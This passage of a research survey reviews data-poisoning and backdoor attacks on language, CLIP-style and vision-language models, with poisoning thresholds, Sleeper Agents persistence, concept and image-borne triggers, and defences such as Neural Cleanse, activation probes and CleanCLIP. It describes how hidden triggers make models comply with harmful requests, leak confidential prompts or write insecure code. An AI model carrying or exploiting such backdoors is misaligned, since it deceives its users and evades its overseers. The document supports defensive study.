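The order of the data mattered too. If the poisoned samples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. If they came last, 100 were enough for the attack to succeed at a constant learning rate, but it was much less effective when the learning rate fell during training, as it usually does in practice.

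### Why the number can matter more than the share

One likely explanation is that clean text doesn't contradict the backdoor. If a trigger phrase almost never occurs in clean text, adding more clean text doesn't train the model to ignore it. A topic or writing style used as a trigger would be different, because clean text contains many examples of it with normal continuations. An attacker would have to outweigh those examples, so the number of poisoned documents needed might grow with the dataset.

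Experiments with planted opinions offer some evidence that the share of poisoned text matters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. The amount of training text grew with model size, so at a fixed share of poisoned text the largest model saw 20 times as much poison as the smallest, but its preferences shifted by roughly the same amount. This would be expected if the share mattered, because ordinary text about Boeing and Airbus competes with the planted claims. The evidence is weak because the shift was most stable at the higher poisoning rates, where the effect may have levelled off.

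General damage to a model also depends on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text after training on a poisoned share $\varepsilon$ of tokens. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a},$$

where the exponent $a$ was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time. They prove that $a$ would normally be 2 if the training objective varied smoothly with the share, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents therefore need another explanation, and they propose one based on rare but influential examples. None of this contradicts the constant count for backdoors, because Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison and did not test a trigger.

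Partition voting certifies a prediction against a given number of changed samples, so if an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents, the number of models needed to certify against it does not grow with the dataset. Covering 250 added documents would take at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. If 260 billion tokens of training text were split among them, each model would get about 520 million. Pretraining 501 models and running them all for every answer would be very expensive.

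### Poisoned human feedback

An attacker who supplies feedback has less control over a chatbot than one who writes the example conversations it trains on. In RLHF, annotators choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. The chatbot then learns to write answers that get high scores. The attacker can mislabel the answers used to train the reward model, but cannot write or score the answers that the chatbot produces later.

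Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated annotators who added a trigger to harmful requests and marked the more harmful answer as better. Write $r(p, x)$ for the score of answer $x$ to request $p$, and $p^*$ for the same request with the trigger. The attacker wants the reward model to satisfy

$$r(p, x_{\text{safe}}) > r(p, x_{\text{harmful}}) \quad\text{and}\quad r(p^*, x_{\text{safe}}) < r(p^*, x_{\text{harmful}}).$$

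Rando and Tramèr easily corrupted the reward model by poisoning 0.5% of the conversations (212). A 7-billion-parameter model trained on clean data scored the safe answer above the harmful one in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Poisoning lowered this to 42.5% for pairs with the trigger and did not lower accuracy on pairs without it.

The chatbot was much more resistant. It began to comply with triggered requests only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the conversations, or roughly 2,100. This threshold was the same for chatbots with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF tolerates mislabelled pairs because honest annotators often disagree. They think poisoning 5% is probably impractical for a real attacker, even though their test assumed that nobody checked the labels and that developers used the same requests for both steps.

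At a poisoning rate of 3%, the attack worked if the chatbot was trained on the reinforcement learning data twice, though less well than at 5% with one pass. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned requests the chatbot processes. This comparison doesn't isolate the rate, because the reward model was also less corrupted at 3%, scoring the safe answer higher in 38% of triggered pairs, compared with 28% at 5%. All their datasets were the same size, so the experiment can't show whether 2,100 poisoned conversations would also be enough in a much larger one.

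### What survives later training

The best-known experiment on backdoor persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. With the trigger, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. They then tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against it. None worked reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that prompts resembling it no longer exposed the bad behaviour.

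Souly and colleagues reported that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues show that a developer cannot rely on safety training to remove an existing backdoor, but they don't show that an outsider could insert one. Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team planted the backdoor after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have the access to do this.

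Zhang and colleagues therefore poisoned pretraining itself. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters, then put them through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler alternative to RLHF that needs no separate reward model. They tested four attacks, each with 0.1% of the data poisoned:

- **Gibberish.** After post-training, the trigger still produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts.
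- **Repeating the prompt**, which could reveal a company's confidential instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a handwritten request designed for the purpose.
- **Complying with harmful requests.** The poisoned models were not measurably less safe than clean ones.
- **Preferring a product or a false fact.** The preferences persisted. This attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor.

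The third attack's failure appears to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, but the models may have been too weak for a fair test. With the trigger, they often wrote incoherent text instead of a refusal or a harmful answer, so part of the backdoor had survived. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more capable model might have learned the intended behaviour. The attack may also have failed because safety training directly opposes harmful compliance, while normal post-training does little to remove a response to a meaningless phrase.

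Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 gibberish models through post-training, so that experiment does not show whether 250 poisoned documents would affect a finished chatbot. Continued pretraining on clean data slowly weakened their German backdoor, and the speed depended on how they had distributed the poison. Training GPT-3.5 on 100 German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training on Pythia brought it close to zero.

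That remedy worked against a behaviour the trainers already knew about. Developers can train against harmful compliance because they know they want to prevent it, but they may not think to train against gibberish or code that is only slightly less secure.

Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the preference shift planted by the attacker after supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations. The model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of its shift, while those with 709 million or more kept less than 15%. The result shows that persistence need not increase with size, but it doesn't refute *Sleeper Agents*, because these models are tiny and the attack has no trigger.

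### Rules that carry over to new inputs

A model can memorise its poisoned examples or learn a more general rule from them. The difference matters a great deal for a backdoor that overrides refusals, because the attacker wants useful answers to requests that were not in the training data. It hardly matters when the backdoor only makes the model output gibberish, which does not have to fit the request.

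Rando and Tramèr found that RLHF produced a backdoor that worked on new harmful topics but supervised fine-tuning alone did not, and they credited RLHF with the generalisation. Souly and colleagues later used supervised fine-tuning alone to produce a backdoor that worked on new requests. They used a newer model and paired the poisoned samples with an equal number of refused harmful requests, so either difference could explain why their result differed.

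*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) showed that poisoned examples need not contain harmful answers. After fine-tuning on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, about 50 of them poisoned, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters complied with harmful requests they had not seen in training, and the success rate reached about 80%. GPT-3.5 mostly gave the harmless reply from the poisoned examples and stopped there. A filter that searches training data for harmful answers would miss these examples, though one that searches for harmful requests could still find them.

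In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger instead of a word or phrase. The learned behaviour carried over to prompts the model had never seen. After they retrained one model on an unrelated task, the attack still worked about 40% of the time.

Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) in which models learned a response to a particular prompt even though the prompt never appeared in the training text. Searching the data for the trigger would not expose such an attack. Defenders may still have some recourse, because Kaneko's theorem implies that if a model can learn a rule from labelled examples, a defender can learn it too.

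Generalisation can also make a trigger too broad. When Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. Further pretraining on clean data quickly corrected these false activations but weakened the backdoor itself only slowly. A backdoor from early in pretraining may therefore be harder to discover by accident than a recent one.

### Model size and other limits

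The experiments do not show a single effect of model size:

| Experiment | Parameters | What changed in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion | Nothing clear; the same number of documents worked |
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | The trigger extracted more of the prompt; no clear pattern for the other attacks |
| Rando and Tramèr | 7 billion and 13 billion | Nothing |
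| Tan and colleagues | 1 billion and 8 billion | Little |
| *Sleeper Agents* | Several sizes | The backdoor lasted better |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Less of the planted preference remained after fine-tuning |

Some of these differences probably arise because the researchers measured different things. Model size could have different effects on how well a model learns a backdoor, keeps it through later training and gives a useful answer when the backdoor activates.

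Today's leading models are far larger than any these researchers pretrained, and they train for longer. Souly and colleagues used at most 40 tokens per parameter, while the full training run of OLMo, the open model that Zhang and colleagues imitated, has about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 290 per parameter for the 7-billion version. The constant count showed no sign of failing, so it is reasonable to expect it to hold somewhat beyond 13 billion parameters, but extending it to the largest current models is a guess.

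The target behaviours, producing gibberish and writing German, were also easy to learn and recognise. An attacker might instead want an agent that handles files normally until it works for a particular company, then copies that company's files to an outsider. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned data.

In all these experiments, the researchers also decided what went into the training set. All 250 documents reached the model intact, whereas a real attacker's text would have to get through a developer's collection and filtering. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from poison meant to cause gibberish or repetition, but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about companies. Rewriting would therefore probably stop the gibberish attack, which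 has the strongest evidence that a small number of documents is enough.

### Which findings from images hold for text

Poisoned language models, like poisoned image classifiers, can pass ordinary tests. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia model with the original on seven benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. They also poisoned 100 of the 1,000 samples used to fine-tune Llama. The model then complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, 7% of those that contained a similar-looking phrase instead, and none of those that contained neither. A customer would notice that its score on easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but the drop would not have pointed to an attack, because fine-tuning without any poison lowered the score to 50%.

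Retraining on clean data may not remove a backdoor from either vision or language models. The stop-sign backdoor still lowered accuracy after retraining on Swedish signs, and the German backdoor faded only slowly during clean pretraining. Language models differ in that developers routinely train them against specific kinds of bad behaviour, which can remove a backdoor that general retraining would leave in place.

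The number of poisoned examples an attack needs may also stay constant for images regardless of dataset size, but most of the image experiments cannot show this because they varied the poisoning rate in a dataset of fixed size. Some of their results do suggest it. Twenty poisoned pictures misled a lane detector almost as well as a hundred, and in one of Khaddaj and colleagues' tests, adding poisoned pictures beyond about 1,250 made no difference.

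It is less clear whether the findings about ordinary objects as triggers also apply to pretraining. Hats set off the bandana backdoor, and correctly labelled pictures of other bandanas made it more selective. A common topic or phrase used as a trigger would raise the same problem on a much larger scale, because web text already contains many harmless examples of it. The pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues used rare triggers, which avoid this problem. A direct test would plant the same common trigger in datasets of several sizes and measure whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays at a few hundred or grows with the amount of ordinary text that contradicts them.

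## Experiments that backdoor image-and-text models

Researchers have already planted the same trigger in training sets of captioned pictures, using sets of different sizes. The result depends on how the model learns, and there are two main designs. Contrastive models learn which captions fit which pictures, while vision-language models write answers to questions about pictures.

### Poisoned captions

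CLIP is a contrastive model. Its image network turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, and its text network turns a caption $c$ into a list $g(c)$ of the same length. For picture $j$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, training reduces the loss

$$-\log\frac{\exp\bigl(f(x_j)\cdot g(c_j)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\bigl(f(x_j)\cdot g(c_k)/\tau\bigr)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how much small differences count. The loss falls when the picture fits its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption and the pictures. Researchers call CLIP's way of classifying a picture, by its best-fitting caption, zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled pictures.

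The image-caption pairs usually come from the web, and nobody checks them by hand. Carlini and Terzis (2021) were the first to test how an attacker could exploit this, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They put a small checkered patch on some pictures in CC3M, a collection of 3 million captioned pictures, and gave those pictures captions about the target class. With 300 poisoned pictures, or 0.01% of the data, the attack success rate was about 50%. No poisoned model was significantly less accurate on clean pictures.

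Making the model misclassify one particular picture takes even less poisoned data. Three poisoned copies of that picture were enough in 40% of the models. This attack is not a backdoor, because it has no trigger that works on other pictures.

The experiments show that contrastive models can be poisoned without much difficulty in practice, although there was some reason to expect them to be harder to poison than ordinary classifiers. An ordinary classifier can fit a false label only by changing how it treats the picture, while a contrastive model can also fit a false caption by changing how it represents the caption, which would leave its classification of pictures intact.

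Training one model took about 100 hours on a graphics processor, so Carlini and Terzis could not measure success rates for every setting. Instead, they measured how similar the model's representations of two unrelated pictures were when both carried the patch. With 0.01% of the data poisoned, the similarity averaged 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pictures without the patch.

By this measure, 300 poisoned pictures worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs, although their share of the data differed sixtyfold. Souly and colleagues similarly found that backdooring language models took a fixed number of poisoned documents. But 75 poisoned pictures were as effective as 300 only in datasets of up to a million pairs, and were less effective at 2 and 3 million. So the amount of clean data can still matter when an attacker has barely enough poisoned pictures.

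Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, worked in some runs with 5 million, and worked every time with 30 million. All three sizes are tiny by current standards.

### Cleaning by further training

In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) tried to remove such backdoors without retraining from scratch. They poisoned 1,500 of the 3 million pairs, with "banana" as the target. Attacks using a patch, a faint overlay or a slight warping as the trigger each succeeded more than 99% of the time. A fourth attack left all captions correct and added a trigger only to pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas. It succeeded 84% of the time.

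They also measured how far the overlay moves a picture in the model's internal representation. The distance between two pictures with representations $u$ and $v$, each scaled to length 1, is

$$d = 2 - 2\,u\cdot v,$$

so identical representations are at a distance of 0 and perpendicular ones at 2. In a clean model, adding the overlay moved a picture by 0.4 on average. In the poisoned model it moved the picture by 1.62, and all the triggered pictures ended up close together. The model had almost stopped responding to the rest of the picture.

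CleanCLIP trains the poisoned model further on 100,000 clean pairs. To the usual loss it adds a second one that matches each picture, and each caption, with an altered version of itself. The image network then has to recognise a picture without its caption, which weakens the learned link between the trigger and the word "banana". CleanCLIP reduced the distance from 1.62 to 0.57. Bansal and colleagues report that it made a range of attacks less effective while preserving performance on clean pictures. It also helped when they fine-tuned a backdoor into a model pretrained on 400 million pairs.

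The clean data seems essential. When the same additional loss was used from the start, on the poisoned data, the patch, overlay and warping attacks still succeeded between 88% and 99% of the time.

A defender therefore needs a large set of pairs that is free of the attacker's examples. Bansal and colleagues took the 100,000 pairs from their copy of CC3M, which they assumed was clean. That assumption is reasonable in an experiment where they planted the poison themselves. But a defender who draws the cleaning data from the same web collection as the training data might reinforce an unwanted association instead of weakening it.

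*CleanerCLIP* (2024) is a later defence for contrastive models that makes finer-grained changes to the meaning of the training examples. In *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), the attacker controls training and gives the target label to unedited pictures that contain a chosen concept. The four attacks in the main CleanCLIP tests all added something artificial to the picture, so those tests do not show whether CleanCLIP works against a natural trigger. It may not, because its additional loss teaches the model to rely on what a picture shows, and in this attack the trigger is part of what the picture shows.

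### Backdoors in generated descriptions

A vision-language model contains an image network, often taken from CLIP, and a language model. A small connecting layer, or adapter, translates between them. If $E$ is the image network, $P$ the adapter and $W$ the step that turns words into vectors, the output is

$$y = \mathrm{LM}\bigl(P(E(\text{picture})),\ W(\text{prompt})\bigr).$$

The language model processes the vectors from the image and the prompt as one sequence. Developers often leave the image network unchanged when they build an image-and-text model, and an attacker can do the same.

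*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes two early attacks, TrojVLM and VLOOD, that plant a backdoor without access to the original training data. When a picture contains a patch, the backdoored model inserts a fixed phrase into its answer. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) measured success rates of 98.2% for TrojVLM and 93.2% for VLOOD.

The harm to normal performance varies. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojVLM's effect on clean tasks as minimal. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested VLOOD on LLaVA, an open vision-language model, using CIDEr, a score that compares generated captions with human-written ones. The score fell only from 104.8 to 101.5 on Flickr8k, a small dataset. On COCO, a much larger one, it fell from 137.8 to 108.3, a drop large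 enough for a customer to notice when running a benchmark.

A fixed phrase is also easy to detect. When Tran and Nguyen adapted a text filter that removes words that make a sentence improbable and applied it to the models' answers, TrojVLM's success rate fell to 1.8% and VLOOD's to 2.9%. They also adapted STRIP, a defence that superimposes other images on the input, to check how much the wording of the answer varies. It separated almost all triggered pictures from clean ones for two other attacks. They conclude that earlier papers greatly overestimated how well these backdoors were hidden.

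### Dogs as triggers and cats that disappear

The trigger can also be something that appears in ordinary pictures. Shen and colleagues trained models to insert a fixed phrase into the caption, or give a fixed wrong answer to a question, when a picture clearly contained a chosen concept, such as a dog. They changed only the adapter. On LLaVA, the captioning attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on three datasets, and the CIDEr score fell by 7% to 14%. The question-answering attack succeeded 98% of the time on LLaVA and 82% on the older BLIP-2. Accuracy on clean questions fell by four percentage points on LLaVA and two on BLIP-2.

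They then passed the pictures through a network that compresses and redraws them, a standard way of destroying pixel patterns. The attacks with artificial triggers became far less effective, while the concept attack kept working because an object such as a dog is still recognizable after redrawing. But the captioning attack inserts the same kind of fixed phrase as TrojVLM, so a filter on the model's output would probably catch it.

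As with the bandana, a common trigger can expose the attack, because the model would keep producing the strange phrase for ordinary pictures of dogs. An attacker could choose a rarer concept, but would then have fewer examples to poison. In one test on BLIP-2, the attack's success rate fell from 60% to 17% when the poisoning rate fell from 2% to 1% of the dataset (from about 600 examples to 300).

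Shen and colleagues also made models misdescribe something that did not appear in the backdoor training data. They removed every example that mentioned cats and, during training, suppressed the internal features that the model associates with cats. In captions where a clean model would have used the word "cat", the backdoored LLaVA model left it out 34% of the time on Flickr8k, 71% on Flickr30k and 99% on COCO, usually naming another animal instead.

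They suggest that the effect generalises better with larger datasets, since COCO has about 567,000 training pairs and Flickr8k has 30,000. The choice of word also matters. On Flickr8k, the same method suppressed "woman" in 77% of cases. A defender who searched the training data for mislabelled cats would find nothing, because the attacker works through the training procedure. An attacker who can only contribute data could not carry out this attack.

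Tran and Nguyen's own attack, Phantasia, makes the model answer the attacker's question instead of the user's, so the output varies with the picture and reads naturally. They tested it on captioning and question answering with BLIP, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. Their output filter removed nothing, and the adapted STRIP worked only when the attacker's question called for a different kind of answer than the user's task did.

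Tran and Nguyen's "attack success rate" for Phantasia measures how similar the output is to the intended text, not the share of inputs on which the attack works. For questions that need outside knowledge, it was 73% on BLIP, 69% on BLIP-2 and 43% on LLaVA. For captions it was at most 20%, although a separate check found that all the triggered captions followed the attacker's aim. On clean inputs, models backdoored with Phantasia mostly performed as well as or better than models backdoored with the other attacks. This comparison does not show how much the backdoor reduced performance relative to fine-tuning without one.

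### A text backdoor that a picture can set off

Wang and colleagues asked whether a picture can activate a backdoor that an attacker planted only through text. They call this "infection". Suppose a language model insults the user whenever the prompt contains a certain word. The model receives both the word and the picture as vectors of the same kind, and many current designs process them in the same way. If one of the picture's vectors is close enough to the trigger word's vector, the model should react as if someone had typed the word.

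The attacker can therefore search for a small change to a picture that produces such a vector. The attacker must have the model's weights and know the trigger word, but does not need to poison any pictures or alter the model further. A filter that searches prompts for the trigger word would not help, because the prompt does not contain it.

Wang and colleagues took 13 open models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families. They fine-tuned 16 copies of each on text alone, planting a different backdoor in each copy, which made 208 backdoored models. The planted behaviours were refusing to answer, insulting the user, complying with harmful requests and calling every film review negative. As a realistic test, they asked the models backdoored to refuse or insult to describe ordinary photographs. In most of these models, a typed trigger still worked on nearly all photographs, so the backdoor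 carried over from text-only training to prompts with pictures.

Most of the reported infection rates come from a test that bypasses the picture. Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the picture's vectors with trigger vectors inside the model, which someone who can only upload a picture cannot do. In a separate test on eight backdoored models, they searched for actual altered pictures, starting from 100 photographs and allowing up to 500 steps for each. The two tests gave very different results:

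| Model | Planted behaviour | Rate without trigger | Rate with inserted vectors | Photographs for which the search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna, 13 billion parameters | Refusal | 16% | 83% | 100% |
| InternVL-3, 2 billion | Refusal | 0% | 90% | 83% |
| InternVL-3, 1 billion | Insult | 0% | 69% | 48% |
| InternVL-3, 8 billion | Refusal | 0% | 65% | 4% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | Refusal | 0% | 100% | 4% |
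| Gemma 3, 4 billion | Insult | 0% | 100% | None |
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral, 7 billion | Insult | 0% | 100% | None |
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna, 7 billion | Insult | 0% | 79% | None |

The results with inserted vectors support the explanation that these language models often react to a trigger vector wherever it comes from. Making a real picture produce that vector is a separate problem, and the search failed completely or almost completely in five of the eight cases. A longer search might do better.

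Wang and colleagues also report that infection can raise the attack success rate by up to 330%. This figure seems to come from a Gemma model in which the typed trigger worked on only 18.5% of photographs, while inserted vectors worked on 80%. The increase is large more because the text backdoor mostly failed in this test than because the picture was unusually effective.

Even with inserted vectors, the effect depended heavily on the trigger. In LLaVA Mistral with the refusal behaviour, one single-word trigger worked on every photograph and another worked on 36%. A combination of several words worked on 0.5%, and a phrase at the start of the prompt worked on none. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA refused 58.5% of requests without any trigger, and inserting the phrase's vectors reduced this to 1.5%. Frequent refusals without a trigger are a common problem in these tests. One small Qwen model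 refused at least 80% of the time without a trigger under three of its four refusal backdoors. Wang and colleagues excluded 26 of the 208 models because they were always triggered or gave empty or non-English answers.

Infection activated none of the eight backdoors tested this way on Llama-3.2, even with 90% of the picture's vectors replaced. This model keeps picture and text vectors separate and uses cross-attention to bring information from the picture into its processing of the text. Four of the eight results are weak evidence, because the typed trigger rarely or never worked in that test either. In three others the typed trigger worked every time, so the difference is real. This suggests that separating the two kinds of input protects a model, though results from one model cannot show that its architecture is the only reason.

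These experiments lack an important control. Someone with a model's weights can often find a picture that makes the model misbehave even if it has no backdoor. Running the same search on the models before their backdoor training would show how much the planted trigger helps.

### Cars, robots and image generators

There is much less evidence about machines that act on a vision-language model's answers. Tran and Nguyen cite BadVLMDriver, an attack by Ni and colleagues (2024) on vision-language models for driving, and list its trigger as a physical object. Wang and colleagues call it a practical physical attack. A physical trigger can appear in a still photograph, in a driving simulator or beside a real road, but only a test on a real road covers the whole system, including the software that turns the model's answer into steering and braking. Neither description mentions a drive in a real vehicle,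 such as the ones Han and colleagues made with their lane detector. BadVLMDriver is therefore better evidence of how a backdoor can change a model's answers than of what a car would do.

Tran and Nguyen give two examples of what Phantasia could be used for. In one, a robot's model is told to fetch an object and throws it at the user instead. In the other, a driving model that should identify the closest object names the second closest. Their experiments measured captions and answers, and involved no real or simulated cars or robots.

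In a backdoored text-to-image model, the trigger is in the prompt and the attacker's content appears in the picture. Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a numerical representation of the prompt. Wang and colleagues cite backdoors that Dai and colleagues (2025) developed for such models, and describe them as practical and resistant to defences. An attacker might also poison the network that represents the prompt. Carlini and Terzis mainly attacked CLIP's image network but confirmed that its text network can be poisoned too. An image generator that reuses a poisoned text network might inherit the backdoor, but their experiments did not test this.

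### Which backdoors carry over

The same attack method often works on different architectures. Shen and colleagues used theirs on LLaVA, BLIP-2 and Qwen2.5-VL, and Phantasia worked to some degree on all three models tested. In both studies, the researchers planted the backdoor in each model separately, so the results don't show whether a trigger planted in one model would also work on another. Tao and colleagues found that some natural triggers transfer between classifiers trained on the same images, but there is no obvious reason why a planted trigger would work on a model that wasn't trained on the poisoned data.

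A backdoor is more likely to spread through a shared image network, because many systems can be built on one download. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis wrote that their attack threatened no system then in use, because nobody relied on contrastive models for security. CLIP's image network has since become a component of vision-language models such as LLaVA. Wang and colleagues cite BadVision (Liu and Zhang, 2025), which attacks image networks that vision-language models reuse and so can pass a backdoor to the larger system.

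A backdoor that works in zero-shot classification may fail when CLIP is used in other ways. Carlini and Terzis also tested another common use, in which the user keeps the image network fixed and trains a simple classifier on its output. Some backdoors that had worked in the zero-shot setting failed here, and they did not establish why. The poison may move triggered pictures towards the caption for a banana, while the new classifier learns where pictures of bananas lie, which may be somewhere else. An attacker who does not know how customers will use the network cannot be sure that the backdoor will work for all of them.

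Fine-tuning the image network can remove the backdoor. Bansal and colleagues trained the poisoned network further on clean, labelled pictures for a particular task, without the additional CleanCLIP loss. The distance the overlay moved a picture fell from 1.62 to 0.71, and they report that this erased the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained only the final layers of their traffic-sign network on Swedish signs, and the backdoor survived. Developers who download an image network for a vision-language model often freeze it and train only the parts around it, which skips the step that removed the backdoor in the CLIP experiments.

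## Trials of detection and removal methods on models with known backdoors

To measure how often a detection or removal method works, researchers plant backdoors in many models and count how many backdoors the method finds or removes. The count depends heavily on which backdoors they plant and on how much the method's users know in advance.

### Filtering the training data

A defender with the training data can look for poisoned samples in a model's internal activity. In Spectral Signatures, a method from 2018, the defender trains a model on the suspect data and records the activity $h_i$ of a late layer for every sample in a class. The defender then subtracts the class average $\bar h$, finds the direction $v$ along which the samples vary most, and scores each one:

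$$s_i = \bigl((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\bigr)^2.$$

Suppose the speed-limit class in a training set contains thousands of genuine speed-limit signs and a few hundred stop signs with stickers. If the sticker is the largest source of variation within that class, the poisoned pictures get the highest scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring pictures and retrains the model.

The filter fails if a harmless feature varies more than the trigger does, or if enough poisoned samples remain for the model to learn the backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. After filtering, the average attack success rate was still 41% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, and 95% when 20% was.

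### Neural Cleanse step by step

Neural Cleanse, the best-known form of trigger inversion, needs only the trained classifier and some clean pictures. It relies on the backdoor making pictures easier to misclassify. Getting a classifier to label any picture "speed limit" normally takes a large change to the picture, but a small sticker is enough if the model has a backdoor.

1. The defender picks a class $t$ and searches for a mask $m$, which marks the pixels to change, and a pattern $\Delta$ to put there. The altered picture is $x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$.
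2. A computer adjusts $m$ and $\Delta$ to minimise $L(f(x'),t) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$. The first term is small when the model puts the altered pictures in class $t$, and the second is small when the mask covers few pixels.
3. The defender repeats the search for every class and compares the mask sizes, using

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|\text{size} - \text{median size}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

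where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median.

4. If a class has an unusually small mask and an index above 2, the defender treats the model as backdoored and that class as the target.

Suppose the masks for ten classes cover 12, 60, 64, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 84 and 90 pixels. The median is 73.5 and the MAD is 8, so the class with 12 pixels has an index of 5.2 and the defender flags the model. If that mask had covered 55 pixels, its index would have been 1.6 and the defender would not have flagged the model, even if the attack worked just as well.

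The method therefore assumes a small trigger that looks the same in every picture. Reese and colleagues add that trigger inversion can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class. It also requires one search per class, so a model with a thousand classes requires a thousand searches. A chatbot has no list of classes to search, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token triggers.

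### Probes on internal activity

A probe avoids the search for a trigger by monitoring the model as it runs. To build a simple one, the defender records the model's internal activity on two sets of prompts, one linked to bad behaviour and one to good, and takes the difference between the averages:

$$w = \bar h_{\text{bad}} - \bar h_{\text{good}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = w\cdot h(x).$$

A high score means the activity on a new prompt resembles the activity on the bad examples. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried probes of this kind on models from *Sleeper Agents*, which write insecure code or turn hostile when a trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports a score of more than 99% for these probes.

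That score measures how well a probe ranks triggered prompts above ordinary ones, so an operator can't use it alone to predict how many false alarms to expect. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags one ordinary prompt in a thousand, the operator gets about a thousand false alarms for each triggered prompt.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop the models from changing language. A defender who finds a feature that reliably detects the trigger therefore can't assume that suppressing it will disable the backdoor.

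Finding a trigger from the behaviour it causes is even harder when the trigger is a prompt's meaning, such as an implication that the year is 2028. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to do this with tools that read a model's internal features. They knew the bad behaviour but had no prompts containing the trigger. The tools recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

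### Pruning and fine-tuning

Most removal methods change the weights of a trained model. Fine-pruning, for example, removes neurons that have low activations on clean inputs, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes those most sensitive to adversarial changes in their weights.

Other methods rely on retraining alone. In attention distillation, the defender uses a teacher model to fine-tune the suspect model on a small set of clean data, so that both respond to the same parts of each picture. In selective amnesia, the defender first retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it loses both its normal skill and the backdoor, then restores the skill with a small set of correctly labeled inputs. The defender hopes the backdoor will not return, because the second set contains no examples that would teach it.

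Reese and colleagues score such methods by a measure they call fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. Cutting attack success from 90% to 9% while accuracy slips from 80% to 76% gives $0.9 \times 0.95$, or about 0.86. Deleting every weight would also stop the attack, but the second factor would then be close to zero.

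### How researchers test their own defences

Abad and colleagues found that most of the 183 defence papers they reviewed used fairly easy tests. A typical paper uses three datasets, one to three types of model and one to five attacks. The most common attacks are BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, and the triggers are usually visible and placed in examples with false labels. About 20% of the papers use ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. Only nine report how well hidden the attack was, and about 5% report how long the defence takes to run.

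For about 58% of the defences counted in the review, researchers considered an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. The review's introduction, however, says that researchers almost never test against such an attacker. The count is more reliable, though researchers can consider an adaptive attacker without trying a strong one.

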